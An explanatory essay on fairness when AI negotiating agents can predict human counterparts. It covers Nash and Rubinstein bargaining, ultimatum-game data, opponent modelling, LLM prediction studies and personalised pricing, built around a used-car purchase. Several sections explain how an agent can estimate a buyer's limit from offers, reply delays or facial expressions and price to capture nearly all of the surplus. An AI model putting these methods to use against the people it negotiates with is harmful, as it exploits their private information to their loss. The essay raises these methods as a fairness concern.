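# Fair bargaining between people and AI agents that can predict them

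## Bargaining and what each side knows

Bargaining is how two parties who could both gain from a deal settle its terms, most often its price. Each side usually knows things the other would like to know, above all the worst terms it would accept. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for its owner, can now negotiate for one side. It may also have a predictive model of the person on the other side, which estimates that person's preferences, limits or next response.

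Suppose Dana wants to buy a used hatchback that a dealer has listed at $12,900. She haggles by text message with the dealer's AI agent. The dealer is the agent's principal, the party it negotiates for, and Dana is its counterpart. She has decided to pay at most $12,000 and has told nobody. The agent has compared her messages with those of several thousand earlier buyers and estimates that her maximum is about $11,900.

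People already haggle with dealers' software. Zach Giacomelli of Toronto, facing a large repair bill on a 2021 BMW X3, asked the dealership about selling the car back to it. A chatbot called Quinn texted him an offer of 27,162.79 Canadian dollars, exactly what he still owed on the car. According to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made by Its AI Chatbot*, Giacomelli told reporters that he then asked for $28,000 and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable". He learned that Quinn was a chatbot only when a salesperson rang to withdraw the offer, according to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay 5000 Extra for Used X3*. The dealership blamed an error, which was in the customer's favour. Dana is in a harder position, because the agent she faces is selling and its estimate of her is good.

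### The case in numbers

A party's reservation price is the worst price it would still accept. Dana's is $12,000. The dealer's is $9,000, because the car would sell for that much at a wholesale auction tomorrow. A party's outside option is what it gets if the negotiation ends without a deal. The dealer's is to sell the car at the auction, and Dana's is to keep her money and go on taking the bus. Outside options help set reservation prices. If a second dealer offered Dana an identical car for $11,000, she would have no reason to pay the first dealer more, so her reservation price would fall to $11,000 even though she likes the car as much as before.

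The surplus is the total gain from the deal, the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, here $3,000. Any price between $9,000 and $12,000 leaves both sides better off than no sale, and the price determines only how they split the $3,000. Dana keeps $2,000 of it if the price is $10,000 and $100 if the price is $11,900.

Each side's reservation price is normally private information, known to that side but not to the other. The seller's ignorance gives the buyer some protection. If a dealer insists on $11,900 without knowing Dana's limit, she may buy a bus pass instead, and that risk gives the dealer a reason to ask for less. The agent's estimate of her limit removes most of this protection, while she knows no more about the dealer's $9,000 limit than before.

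When neither side has such an estimate, people often end up near the middle. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied a house sale with the same structure as Dana's purchase. Buyer and seller both saw an asking price of $240,000 and the same facts about the house, its neighbourhood and recent sales nearby. Each also had a private valuation, $235,000 for the buyer and $225,000 for the seller. The human pairs, whose records came from an earlier experiment, settled at a median price of $230,000 after five or six turns, whether they could write freely or only exchange numbers. The standard theory would pick the same price, but the shared asking price and comparable sales may have helped steer the pairs there, so the result may not hold for bargaining in general.

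### Two arguments for an even split

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) sets out conditions that a reasonable agreement between two rational people should meet. No other available agreement should leave both of them better off. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both should gain equally. If they would choose one agreement from many, they should still choose it when some of the others are no longer available. Nash measured gains in utility, a numerical scale of how much a person prefers one outcome to another, and the units of each person's scale should not affect the result. He proved that only one agreement meets all these conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options.

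For the hatchback, with Dana and the dealer each valuing every dollar alike, the quantity to maximise at a price p is

(12,000 − p) × (p − 9,000).

The product is zero at either end of the range and highest halfway, at $10,500, where each side gains $1,500 and the product is 2,250,000. At $11,500, Dana gains $500 and the dealer $2,500, and the product drops to 1,250,000. If Dana has the second dealer's offer of $11,000, the first bracket becomes (11,000 − p) and the solution moves to $10,000, so the offer saves her $500 even though she doesn't accept it.

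An equal split of the money assumes that both sides value each extra dollar equally. If Dana's satisfaction rises only with the square root of what she saves, so that the first few hundred dollars matter much more to her than the last few, the Nash solution sets the price at $11,000 and she keeps a third of the surplus. Someone with these preferences would rather take a modest saving for certain than gamble on a large one, and the Nash solution gives such a person less. A seller can therefore benefit from knowing her attitude to risk as well as her budget.

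Nash also assumed that the bargainers are equally skilled and that each has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Such knowledge can help both sides. In his example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions without money. Jack's pen is worth 10 units of utility to Bill and 1 to Jack, while Bill's book is worth 4 to Jack and 2 to Bill. In the best exchange, Bill gives four of his five goods for three of Jack's four, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. Two strangers who didn't know each other's tastes might miss half of these trades. Similarly, if a car dealer's agent correctly guesses that Dana would value a long warranty more than it costs to provide, it can make the deal better for both her and the dealer. But only the dealer's side has this knowledge, and it can also use it to set the price.

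Nash left out the haggling. Ariel Rubinstein added it in 1982 with a model in which two players take turns proposing a division until one of them accepts. A dollar agreed one round later is worth only d dollars now, where the discount factor d lies between 0 and 1. Suppose both players have the same d and the proposer's share of the surplus is x. The responder can refuse and become the proposer in the next round, which is worth dx today, so the proposer must offer that much and can keep the rest. This means x = 1 − dx, which gives the first proposer 1/(1 + d) and the other player d/(1 + d). With d at 0.9 the shares are about 53% and 47%, and they approach one half each as d approaches 1. When the players differ in patience, a first proposer with discount factor d₁ facing a responder with d₂ gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). If the dealer's side has a discount factor of 0.99 and Dana, who needs a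 car by Monday, has one of 0.9, the agent's opening offer secures about 92% of the surplus, at a price of roughly $11,750. Patience gives a player bargaining power in this model, and a program can keep texting all week at little cost to its principal.

In Rubinstein's earlier model, the players know each other's discount factors. He dropped that assumption in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985), where the second player is one of two types and the first does not know which. There is typically only one equilibrium of the kind he studied, and it depends on the first player's initial belief about the second player's type. So a different belief about the other side can change the division even if the car, the buyer and the dealer stay the same. An estimate drawn from thousands of earlier customers is such a belief, based on better evidence than a salesperson's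 hunch.

Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, gives a shorter argument for an even split. Whoever has the larger share loses more if the talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough. This argument depends on a real risk of breakdown, and that risk is much smaller for an agent that can judge how hard it can push before Dana walks away.

### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

In the ultimatum game, which economists have used in laboratories since the early 1980s, only one side can make an offer, unlike in haggling. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money whose size both players know. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. If responders cared only about money, they would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who foresaw this would offer the smallest amount possible. In Dana's case, that would mean one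 final price of $11,999.

People do not play the ultimatum game this way. Güth and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 1982 with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 36.7% on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. *Ultimatum game* (Tisserand) later pooled 97 observations from 42 articles and found an average offer of 42.3%. Averages in single studies vary widely, with 26% among 21 participants in Peru and 51% among 11 in Japan. Most recipients refuse offers of 20% of the sum or less, according to the literature reviewed in *Social preferences across different populations*.

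Responders who reject an offer give up money, usually explained as a preference for losing it over accepting unfair treatment. Proposers may make generous offers because they also care about fairness, or only to avoid rejection. *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism* reports rejection rates from a brain-imaging experiment, which show how generous proposers could be just to avoid rejection. The rates come from a single sample and can't be generalized to other people, but they are enough to calculate how much of €10 a proposer would keep on average.

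| Offer to the responder | Offers rejected | Proposer's average take |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 88.1% | €1.1 |
| €2 | 75.8% | €1.9 |
| €3 | 56.7% | €3.0 |
| €5 | 5.1% | €4.7 |

Of the four offers, half is the best one for a wholly selfish proposer facing these responders, because the proposer cannot tell one responder from another. Some responders accepted a single euro. A proposer who could identify them beforehand would offer them one euro and everyone else five.

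Dana's position is weaker than a laboratory responder's for two reasons. First, most experiments use small sums, with a median of 10 US dollars in the results that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected, and responders reject offers less often as the sum grows. The share that proposers offered also fell, though by less than six percentage points between the smallest and largest stakes in their data. With hundreds of dollars at stake, Dana may accept a division that she would refuse if the sum were $10. Second, and more important, a laboratory responder knows the whole sum and can tell when an offer is mean, whereas Dana does not know that the dealer would sell the car for $9,000. A price of $11,900 leaves her 3% of the surplus, but she may see it as a thousand dollars off the list price.

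### Predicting a limit and predicting a move

An agent could try to predict Dana's limit, which is the most she would pay. It could also try to predict her next move, such as whether she will accept, make a counteroffer or leave after a particular offer, given its wording and the point in the conversation. Her limit is a single number, but predicting her moves requires estimating how likely each response is for each of a whole range of possible offers.

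The ultimatum game shows why knowing a person's outside option does not reveal the lowest offer they will accept. A responder who rejects the offer gets nothing, so an estimate based on money alone would put their limit at one cent. A proposer who relied on that estimate would usually be rejected and get nothing. Asking people for their limit does not settle the matter either, because the limit they state beforehand can differ from what they do when they face an actual offer. In some experiments, responders name in advance the smallest share they would take, instead of responding to an actual offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders were less willing to accept under this procedure.

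An agent can also profit from predicting Dana's moves with no idea of her limit. Suppose she has a habit of meeting the seller halfway, which she can't avoid showing when she haggles, even if she keeps her budget secret. Her last bid was $9,500. If the agent comes down to $11,900, she will offer $10,700. If it stays at the list price of $12,900, she will offer $11,200. An agent that has learned only this habit can hold its price, accept her offer and collect an extra $500 for the dealer.

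Salespeople have always tried to predict what buyers will do, and a buyer may get a better car from a seller who understands what they want. Prediction is therefore not unfair in itself. The open questions are which uses of it are unfair to the person on the other side, and which trading rules, disclosures or standards of conduct would prevent them.

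## How an AI predicts a negotiating counterpart

The dealer's agent predicts Dana by collecting evidence about her, estimating from it what she wants and would pay, and using that estimate to forecast her answer to each message it might send. Researchers call this opponent modelling. Many of the methods come from contests between computer programs, and researchers have tried only some of them on people.

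### The evidence

Dana's offers are the most direct evidence. If she moves from $9,500 to $10,700 in one step, the agent learns that she would pay $10,700 and that she makes large concessions. She also takes a risk with each offer, because the dealer can accept it.

How long Dana takes to answer is informative too. In *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025) found that bargainers on eBay take hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. A slow refusal suggests that the offer was nearly good enough. If Dana turns down $11,900 within seconds, it probably didn't tempt her, but if she takes until evening, it may have. A single delay is weak evidence, though, because she may have been at work.

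An agent learns more from a counterpart's actions than from her wording. *Words or Deeds* (2026) tested how well language models predict whether people will cooperate with an agent or let it down. The models predicted better from people's earlier decisions than from what people said, and adding the dialogue to the decisions did not detectably improve the predictions.

The dealer may also have information from outside the conversation, such as the income on Dana's loan application, her postcode or the cars she viewed on its website. This information matters most before she makes an offer, because it helps the agent work out which earlier customers she resembles. If she negotiates on camera, the agent can also try to read her facial expressions.

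### From offers to an estimate

Many negotiations cover more than price, so the agent needs to know what Dana cares about most. A frequency-based preference model estimates this by counting how often each term changes between her offers. Suppose she makes six offers that cover price, warranty and delivery date. All six include a two-year warranty, but the delivery date keeps changing. The model gives the warranty a high weight and the date a low one, on the assumption that people hold on to what matters to them and trade away the rest. It can then estimate how much she would value any package of terms.

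*ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes a program of the same name that keeps a model of its counterpart and updates it with every bid it receives. The program came second out of dozens in the 2022 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 0.001 points behind the winner. Each session had 50 timed rounds, so a program could use what it learned about a counterpart in one round to prepare for the next.

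ChargingBoul also estimates how its rival bargains. After each round, it splits the rival's list of bids in half and counts the different bids in each half. If the second half has more, ChargingBoul adds one to a score and repeats the process on that half alone. A score of five means the bids were still becoming more varied within the last sixteenth of the list. ChargingBoul classes such a rival as "Boulware", a negotiator who holds out until just before the deadline. For other rivals, it calculates a second score in the same way, based on how good the bids were for ChargingBoul, to separate those who concede gradually from those who hardly move.

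This label changes how ChargingBoul bargains in the next round. Its target, on a scale where 1 is the best possible deal, is

g(t) = m + (1 − m)(1 − t^(1/E)),

where t is the share of the time that has passed, m is the lowest target it will fall to, and E sets how early it gives ground. By default, m is 0.5 and E is 0.1, so with 90% of the time gone it still aims for 0.83. If the rival scored seven in the previous round, E falls to 0.05 and the target at the same moment is 0.94. ChargingBoul thus holds out about as long as it expects its rival to.

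It is unclear how much this modelling helped. ChargingBoul won an unofficial rerun of the tournament, and it still ranked first when all the programs ran without their learning mechanisms. Its basic strategy of conceding late may have mattered more than anything it learned about its rivals.

An agent can also express its estimate as a probability and revise it with Bayes' rule. Suppose someone selling a used bicycle knows that half of all buyers value it at $90 and the other half at $60. Buyers of the first type make a fast concession 60% of the time, and buyers of the second type 20% of the time. A fast concession is three times as likely from a $90 buyer, so it multiplies the odds of that type by three. The odds start at 1 to 1, rise to 3 to 1 after one fast concession and reach 9 to 1 after two. The posterior, the probability after taking this evidence into account, is then

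(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.20 = 90%.

If the buyer's third response is slow, the odds halve and the posterior falls to about 82%.

The 90% figure depends on even starting odds and on the two concessions being independent evidence. If only one buyer in ten valued the bicycle at $90, the same concessions would raise the probability to just 50%. A buyer who has to catch a train may concede quickly both times for that reason, in which case the second concession adds almost no evidence about how much the buyer values the bicycle.

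Language models are poor at updating their beliefs about a counterpart during a negotiation. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with TERMS-Bench, a set of simulated price negotiations. The simulated counterpart has a secret reservation price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Each model negotiated 1,800 times and reported its beliefs about the counterpart along the way. For every leading model, the error in these beliefs stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, although more evidence should have reduced it. The largest part of the error came from misjudging the counterpart's stance. Newer, stronger models may do better.

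Estimating a counterpart accurately does not guarantee a good price. Grok 4.20 made the most accurate estimates in TERMS-Bench but earned a middling share of the surplus. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents often inferred what the other side valued without using it to set the price.

### Forecasting the next reply

The agent can use a language model to forecast whether Dana will accept $11,400 tonight. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The agent can give it the conversation up to just before Dana's decision and compare the probabilities of "accept" and "reject". If these are 0.45 and 0.30, with the rest spread over irrelevant words, the agent divides 0.45 by their sum, 0.75, to get a 60% chance that she accepts.

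In opponent simulation, an agent tries out its offers on a language model playing the counterpart before it sends one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method in repeated negotiations between language models in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*. At each turn, their agent comes up with five strategies and writes a message for each. A second model reads the record of earlier negotiations, summarises how the counterpart tends to behave and replies as the counterpart would. The agent simulates the rest of the negotiation for each message, then sends the one that earned the most in simulation.

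In one of the games, a seller whose costs were 43 faced a buyer with a budget of 63, so the surplus was 20. The table shows how much more three models earned than when they just wrote a reply. The middle column gives the results when a model judged which of several candidate messages looked best, without simulating how the negotiation would continue after each one.

| Model and role | Gain from judging the candidates | Gain from simulating the opponent |
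|---|---|---|
| Claude, buyer | +0.68 | +3.02 |
| Claude, seller | +2.06 | +2.80 |
| Qwen, buyer | +4.06 | +10.04 |
| Qwen, seller | +18.10 | +18.54 |
| Llama, buyer | −1.82 | +4.80 |
| Llama, seller | +10.64 | +14.74 |

Liu and colleagues don't give the unit of these gains, so the columns are easier to compare with each other than with the surplus of 20. Simulation had the higher average in all six rows. But Qwen's large gain as a seller came almost entirely from having several messages to choose from, and Claude's differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

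Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a flawed stand-in can distort the agent's estimate of an offer's value. If the stand-in's reply probabilities are off by at most a certain amount at each turn, the error in the estimate is at most the sum of those amounts over the counterpart's remaining turns. Small errors can therefore add up in a long negotiation. If the stand-in for Dana is off by up to five percentage points at each of five turns, the agent could misjudge an offer's value by up to 25% of the most it could gain, or $750 when there is $3,000 to divide.

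The stand-in became more accurate as the record of past negotiations grew. A supplier who bargains with the same buyer every month would leave such a record, but Dana, who is buying one car, would not. The counterparts in these experiments were also language models, which may be easier than people for another language model to imitate.

### How well language models predict people

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports the largest of these tests on human decisions. It draws on 10,050 decisions from earlier experiments in which people played against language models over several rounds. The bargaining games followed Rubinstein's model of alternating offers. In the negotiation games, the two sides haggled over the price of an item. In the persuasion games, a seller recommended products of varying quality and the human decided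 whether to buy. The matrix games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, in which each player picks one of two actions and a table sets their payoffs.

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer. They compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a version of it that the developer had trained further, typically on people's judgements of which answers are better. This extra training, which the paper calls alignment, turns a base model into a helpful assistant.

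Accuracy here is the correlation between the forecasts and what people did, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The analysis excluded pairs in which both models scored below 0.3, or in which either model put too little probability on the possible answers.

| Game | Human decisions | Highest correlation | Comparisons won by the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 0.45 | 75 of 79 |
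| Persuasion | 3,180 | 0.39 | 32 of 36 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 0.42 | 25 of 26 |
| Matrix games | 3,900 | 0.51 | 81 of 94 |

If people accepted half of all offers, a forecaster who predicted only yes or no and was right about 72% of the time would reach a correlation of roughly 0.45 between predictions and decisions. That accuracy is useful to a dealer with thousands of customers, but predictions about any one customer would often be wrong.

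The base models won 213 of 235 comparisons, and 380 of 480 when the researchers included every pair. The gap within a pair could be large. In bargaining, the correlation between predictions and people's decisions was 0.39 for the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and −0.27 for the tuned version, so people tended to accept when the tuned version gave acceptance a lower probability. Asking the models explicitly to predict what a participant had decided did not close the gap.

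Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the extra training, which rewards the fair, cooperative and socially appropriate answers that people prefer. A tuned model therefore comes to expect such behaviour from others, while real bargainers also bluff and retaliate. The timing of the errors supports this explanation. In the first round of bargaining, before anyone had a grievance to act on, the tuned models predicted better in 61 comparisons and the base models in 32. The tuned models' first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion were smaller and could be due to chance. From the second round on, the base models led in bargaining by 82 to 4. The tuned models were also better at predicting one-off matrix games and choices between lotteries, so the extra training had not made them worse at everything.

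A firm could therefore let a tuned model talk to Dana while a base model predicts her replies. The study covered only models that anyone can download, the largest with 72 billion parameters, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the base versions of their leading models. An agent can also learn from records of human play, as Meta's Cicero did for the board game Diplomacy. An agent trained this way may predict people better than a general-purpose model.

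These correlations don't show whether a model can predict how the same person would respond to two different messages. A model can score well just by predicting that people will accept generous offers. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) proposes an experiment, not yet run, to test this. At a chosen point in a negotiation, a coin toss would decide whether a system sends a concession or restates its offer with a reason. One predictor would be given the conversation and the message, another only the conversation, and a third only the acceptance rate for each kind of message. If the first did no better than the other two, it would have learned nothing useful about how this person reacts to a particular message.

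### Reading one person's face

A frown may mean anger in one person and concentration in another, so an agent that uses a general emotion-reading model can misread people. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adapts to each person's face. In the experiment, 66 university students each negotiated twice with a small humanoid robot over the destination, accommodation, dates and activities for a shared holiday. The robot used a fixed emotion model in one session. In the other, it used a model that had trained on the student's face during a six-minute practice negotiation and kept learning during the session.

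Both models estimated how pleasant and how intense the student's feelings were. The robot compared each new estimate with the previous one, after adjusting for what was normal for that student. A positive change counted toward holding firm, and a negative change counted toward conceding. The student's offers and the approaching deadline also affected its decisions.

With the personalised model, the robot's average score rose from 0.73 to 0.75 out of 1, and the share of the students' moves that were concessions rose from 28.1% to 37.4%. The students' scores hardly changed. The robot's gain was small, and it was no longer statistically clear when the researchers looked only at first sessions.

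The experiment also doesn't show that the robot read emotions more accurately. Keskin and colleagues had no independent measure of what the students felt, and the personalised model learned from the fixed model's estimates. The personalised model's intensity readings were higher and more variable than the fixed model's, so the robot may have bargained differently because it received a stronger signal, accurate or not.

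### What limits accuracy

The biggest problem for the dealer's agent is that it sees so little of Dana. She may send only eight or ten messages, while ChargingBoul had up to 50 rounds with each rival and the robot had a practice session with each student. Until she has made a few offers, the agent has to treat her as typical of some group of earlier customers. If she differs from them in a way it can't observe, perhaps because her sister has promised to lend her a car, its starting estimate will be wrong and a handful of messages may not correct it.

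Dana may also bluff. *Words or Deeds* looked at 53 rounds in which people announced a move they had not made before in that game. From people's past decisions alone, the language models predicted a 13% chance that they would do what they had announced. When the models could also read the conversation, that forecast rose to 69%. People actually kept their word 40% of the time. All eight models relied too heavily on what people said. If Dana has conceded every time so far and now writes that $11,000 is her final offer, an agent built on such a model may believe her too readily.

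People may also behave differently once they know that an AI is predicting them. In an experiment with 200 participants, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) offered a choice in which taking only "Box B" meant giving up a guaranteed reward. Some participants were told that an AI had predicted their choice and that its prediction decided what was in Box B. Others were told that a random wheel had decided. Between 42% and 45% of the AI groups gave up the guaranteed reward, substantially more than in the wheel groups. This shows that merely being told about a prediction can change what people do, although the experiment did not involve negotiation. The players in Shapira and colleagues' bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games did not know that they faced an AI, so the accuracy figures from those games may not apply to people who do know.

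In the bicycle example, suppose buyers who value the bicycle at $90 learn that conceding quickly reveals their valuation, and start doing it only 20% of the time, like the other buyers. A fast concession is then equally likely from either type, so the probability that the seller faces a $90 buyer stays at 50%, however many fast concessions the seller sees.

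## How a prediction becomes a larger share

Once the dealer's agent has estimated how likely Dana is to accept each price, it can calculate which one to offer. It multiplies the dealer's profit at each price by the chance that she accepts, and picks the price with the highest result:

expected profit = (price − cost) × chance of acceptance.

The cost here is the $9,000 the car would fetch at auction. Suppose the agent estimates a 60% chance that she accepts $11,400 and a 90% chance that she accepts $10,800. Asking for $11,400 would earn an average of $2,400 × 0.6 = $1,440 above cost, and asking for $10,800 would earn $1,800 × 0.9 = $1,620. The agent therefore asks for $10,800, and its uncertainty saves her $600.

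A more precise estimate removes that saving. Suppose the agent has narrowed its estimate of Dana's limit to between $11,600 and $12,200, with every amount equally likely. It can count on selling at $11,600, for a profit of $2,600. Asking for one dollar more would add a 1-in-600 chance of losing the whole $2,600, an expected loss of more than $4. The agent therefore offers $11,600, and Dana, whose limit is actually $12,000, keeps $400. If the range narrows to between $11,800 and $12,000, the price rises to $11,800 and she keeps $200.

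The chance of acceptance also takes into account that Dana might turn down a price she could afford because it seems unfair, as many responders do with offers in the ultimatum game.

### From a rough estimate to an exact one

A simpler case shows how the division changes as the prediction improves. A seller has an item that costs nothing to provide. The buyer's value, which is the most they would pay, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The seller names one final price, and the buyer accepts if it is no higher than their value.

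With no prediction, the chance that the buyer accepts a price p is (100 − p)/100, so the seller expects to earn p(100 − p)/100. This is highest at a price of 50, where half of all buyers accept and the seller expects to earn 25. The buyers who accept value the item at 75 on average, so their average gain is 25. The other half gain nothing, so the average gain across all buyers is 12.5. If every buyer got the item, there would be 50 to share on average. The remaining 12.5 is lost because buyers who value the item at less than 50 don't buy it.

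Now suppose the seller learns which half of the range the value lies in. If it is in the upper half, the best price is still 50. Every buyer in that half accepts it, and a higher price would lose more in missed sales than it brought in. The seller gets 50 and the buyer gains 25 on average. If the value is in the lower half, the best price is 25, which half of those buyers accept, so the seller expects 12.5 and the buyer 6.25. Averaged over the two halves, the seller expects 31.25 and the buyer about 15.6.

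The same calculation works for finer divisions of the range.

| What the seller knows about the value | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Lost in missed sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it is between 0 and 100 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Which half it is in | 31.25 | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| Which third | 36.1 | 12.5 | 1.4 |
| Which quarter | 39.1 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Which tenth | 45.3 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| The exact value | 50 | 0 | 0 |

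When the seller knows only which half of the range a buyer's value is in, both sides benefit and no buyer is worse off. Buyers with values above 50 still pay 50, and those with values between 25 and 50 can now buy for 25. With finer estimates, the seller charges more to some people who would have bought at 50. A buyer with a value of 95 keeps 45 when the seller knows nothing or only the half, 20 when the seller knows the quarter, and nothing when the seller knows the exact value. Buyers as a group keep the same amount when the seller knows the third as when the seller knows nothing, and they keep less with every finer estimate in the table.

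With exact prediction, everyone who wants the item gets it. The total gain is 50 instead of 37.5, but all of it goes to the seller.

### The same data, grouped differently

The table sorts buyers into bands by value, but real data may group them in other ways. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) identifies which combinations of buyer and seller gains are possible when a seller sets a price for each group. Buyers can't end up worse off, because they don't have to buy. The seller can't earn less than it would from the best single price. Together, they can't gain more than they would if every worthwhile sale took place. The paper proves that any combination within these limits is possible with some grouping.

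In the 0-to-100 case, the seller can end up with 25 to 50, and the buyers with 0 to 25. In the best result for buyers, they and the seller each get 25 (Tekdir, 2026, *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*). That is twice what buyers get without prediction, and the seller earns no more than before.

Suppose six people want the same item, which costs the seller nothing. Two would pay up to $10, two up to $20 and two up to $30. The best single price is $20, which brings in $80 from four buyers and gives the two $30 buyers a gain of $10 each. The seller then learns which of two groups each person belongs to. The first group has both $10 buyers, one $20 buyer and one $30 buyer. Charging $10 to all four brings in $40, and so does charging $20 to the two who would pay it, so the seller loses nothing by choosing $10. The second group has the other $20 buyer and the other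 $30 buyer, and the best price there is $20, which also brings in $40. The seller still earns $80, all six people get the item, and the buyers' total gain doubles from $20 to $40.

This works because the first group includes just enough high-value buyers to make the low price worth charging. A 2013 version of the paper suggests that an internet company holding data on consumers might release it in this form if it wanted to benefit them, perhaps under pressure from regulators. A seller acting in its own interest would rather know each person's limit and collect $120. The dealer's agent works for the dealer, so Dana can't expect it to learn only as much as suits her. Even under the helpful grouping, two buyers with the same $20 limit pay different prices, one $10 and the other $20, so buyers would still have a reason to hide their limits.

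How much buyers could lose depends on how their values are spread. Tekdir shows that, when values lie between 0 and 100, buyers facing a single price can gain at most about 36.8 on average. This happens when the seller would earn the same from any price from 36.8 to 100, and so has no reason to charge more than 36.8. Exact prediction would let the seller take all of this gain, which is about three times what buyers would lose if their values were evenly spread.

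### Personalised prices in the field

ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service, was charging small businesses $99 a month when it let the economists Dubé and Misra test other prices on new customers (*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, 2023). They first showed randomly chosen prices to several thousand businesses. They then used machine learning to estimate how each business would respond to price, based on details it had entered when registering, such as its state, the type of job and the benefits it offered employees. They used these estimates to calculate the most profitable single price, $327, and the most profitable price for each customer.

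The personalised prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. Dubé and Misra estimated that these prices would raise profit per prospective customer by 19%, from $39.01 under the best single price to $46.57. Consumer surplus, the buyers' total gain, would fall by 25%, even though 63% of customers would be charged less than the single price of $327. The loss would fall on a minority with a high willingness to pay, often larger companies offering full-time jobs and generous benefits.

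Buyers lost about $24 each on average while ZipRecruiter gained less than $8, so the total gain shrank. Exact predictions would have increased the total gain, but these estimates were far from exact. Even with all its data, the firm would have made only 30% of the profit it could have made by knowing the most each customer would pay.

Much of the harm came from the highest prices. About a quarter of the personalised prices were above $399, the highest price tested in the experiment, so the model's estimates for them were extrapolations. ZipRecruiter's managers didn't want to charge more than $499. With that cap, the estimated profit gain was 8% and the loss of consumer surplus 2%.

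The second experiment tested the capped prices on new customers. The capped prices brought in $41.59 per prospective customer, compared with $37.79 from a flat price of $249. Both figures were close to the model's predictions, but the difference between them could be due to chance. The effects on buyers remain estimates, because a purchase at $200 doesn't show how much more the customer would have paid.

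Dubé and Misra also calculated prices for 62 combinations of the six kinds of customer data. Every combination left buyers with less in total than the best single price did, and the least harmful left them with 87% as much. But more data was not always worse for buyers, since using all six kinds left them 1.4% better off than using one combination of three. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris proved that some ways of grouping customers can benefit buyers, but none of these 62 combinations did.

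Estimates for ride-hailing follow a similar pattern. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, prices based on each rider's sensitivity to price and waiting time would raise a platform's profit by about 8% compared with uniform pricing. Consumer surplus would fall by 2–3%, although 62.5% of riders would be better off. Riders willing to pay more for a shorter wait would bear the losses.

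Whether Dana gains or loses depends on what the dealer would have done without the estimate. If Dana would have bargained the price down to $10,500, she pays $1,100 more with a personalised offer of $11,600. If the dealer would have held out for $12,500 from everyone, the estimate lets her buy a car she would not have bought at that price.

A seller that charges the most each customer will pay may also lose later sales, which the offer rule does not count. In a field experiment by Anderson and Simester, some customers who had recently paid a higher price for an item saw it at a deep discount. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) reports that these customers placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. In Xie's own model, where the buyer also has an agent, a more precise estimate does not always raise the seller's return, because the buyer's side may respond by checking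 or refusing more offers. Dana buys a car once every several years, so the dealer has fewer later sales to lose with her than a shop has with a regular customer.

### Agents that know but don't use it

ZipRecruiter set its prices directly from its estimates. An agent that haggles in conversation must instead turn its information into a series of offers and replies, which language models have often done badly.

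*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, published in May 2026, tested whether a seller benefits from knowing a buyer's priorities. Two copies of the language model Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. In one condition, the seller had a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. It was told to demand something in return for each concession and to leave the buyer just enough to accept.

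The list helped the buyer, whose average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 when the seller was informed, on a scale from 0 (the point at which a side would walk away) to 1 (its ideal deal). The seller's average fell from 0.45 to 0.40, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. With another model, DeepSeek-R1, the buyer again gained and the seller did not.

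The sellers understood the list and correctly named the buyer's priorities in their private reasoning. But they tended to give the buyer what was on the list and ask for little in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either side proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. Making both agents write out what they would give and ask for in a trade before each offer did not bring the deals closer to an efficient exchange.

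Older models were also sensitive to opening prices. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) had three versions of Google's Gemini bargain for a camera. When the seller opened at $520 instead of $550, the average final price was $5 to $15 lower. Letting the buyer make the first offer lowered the price further for two of the three models and raised it for the third.

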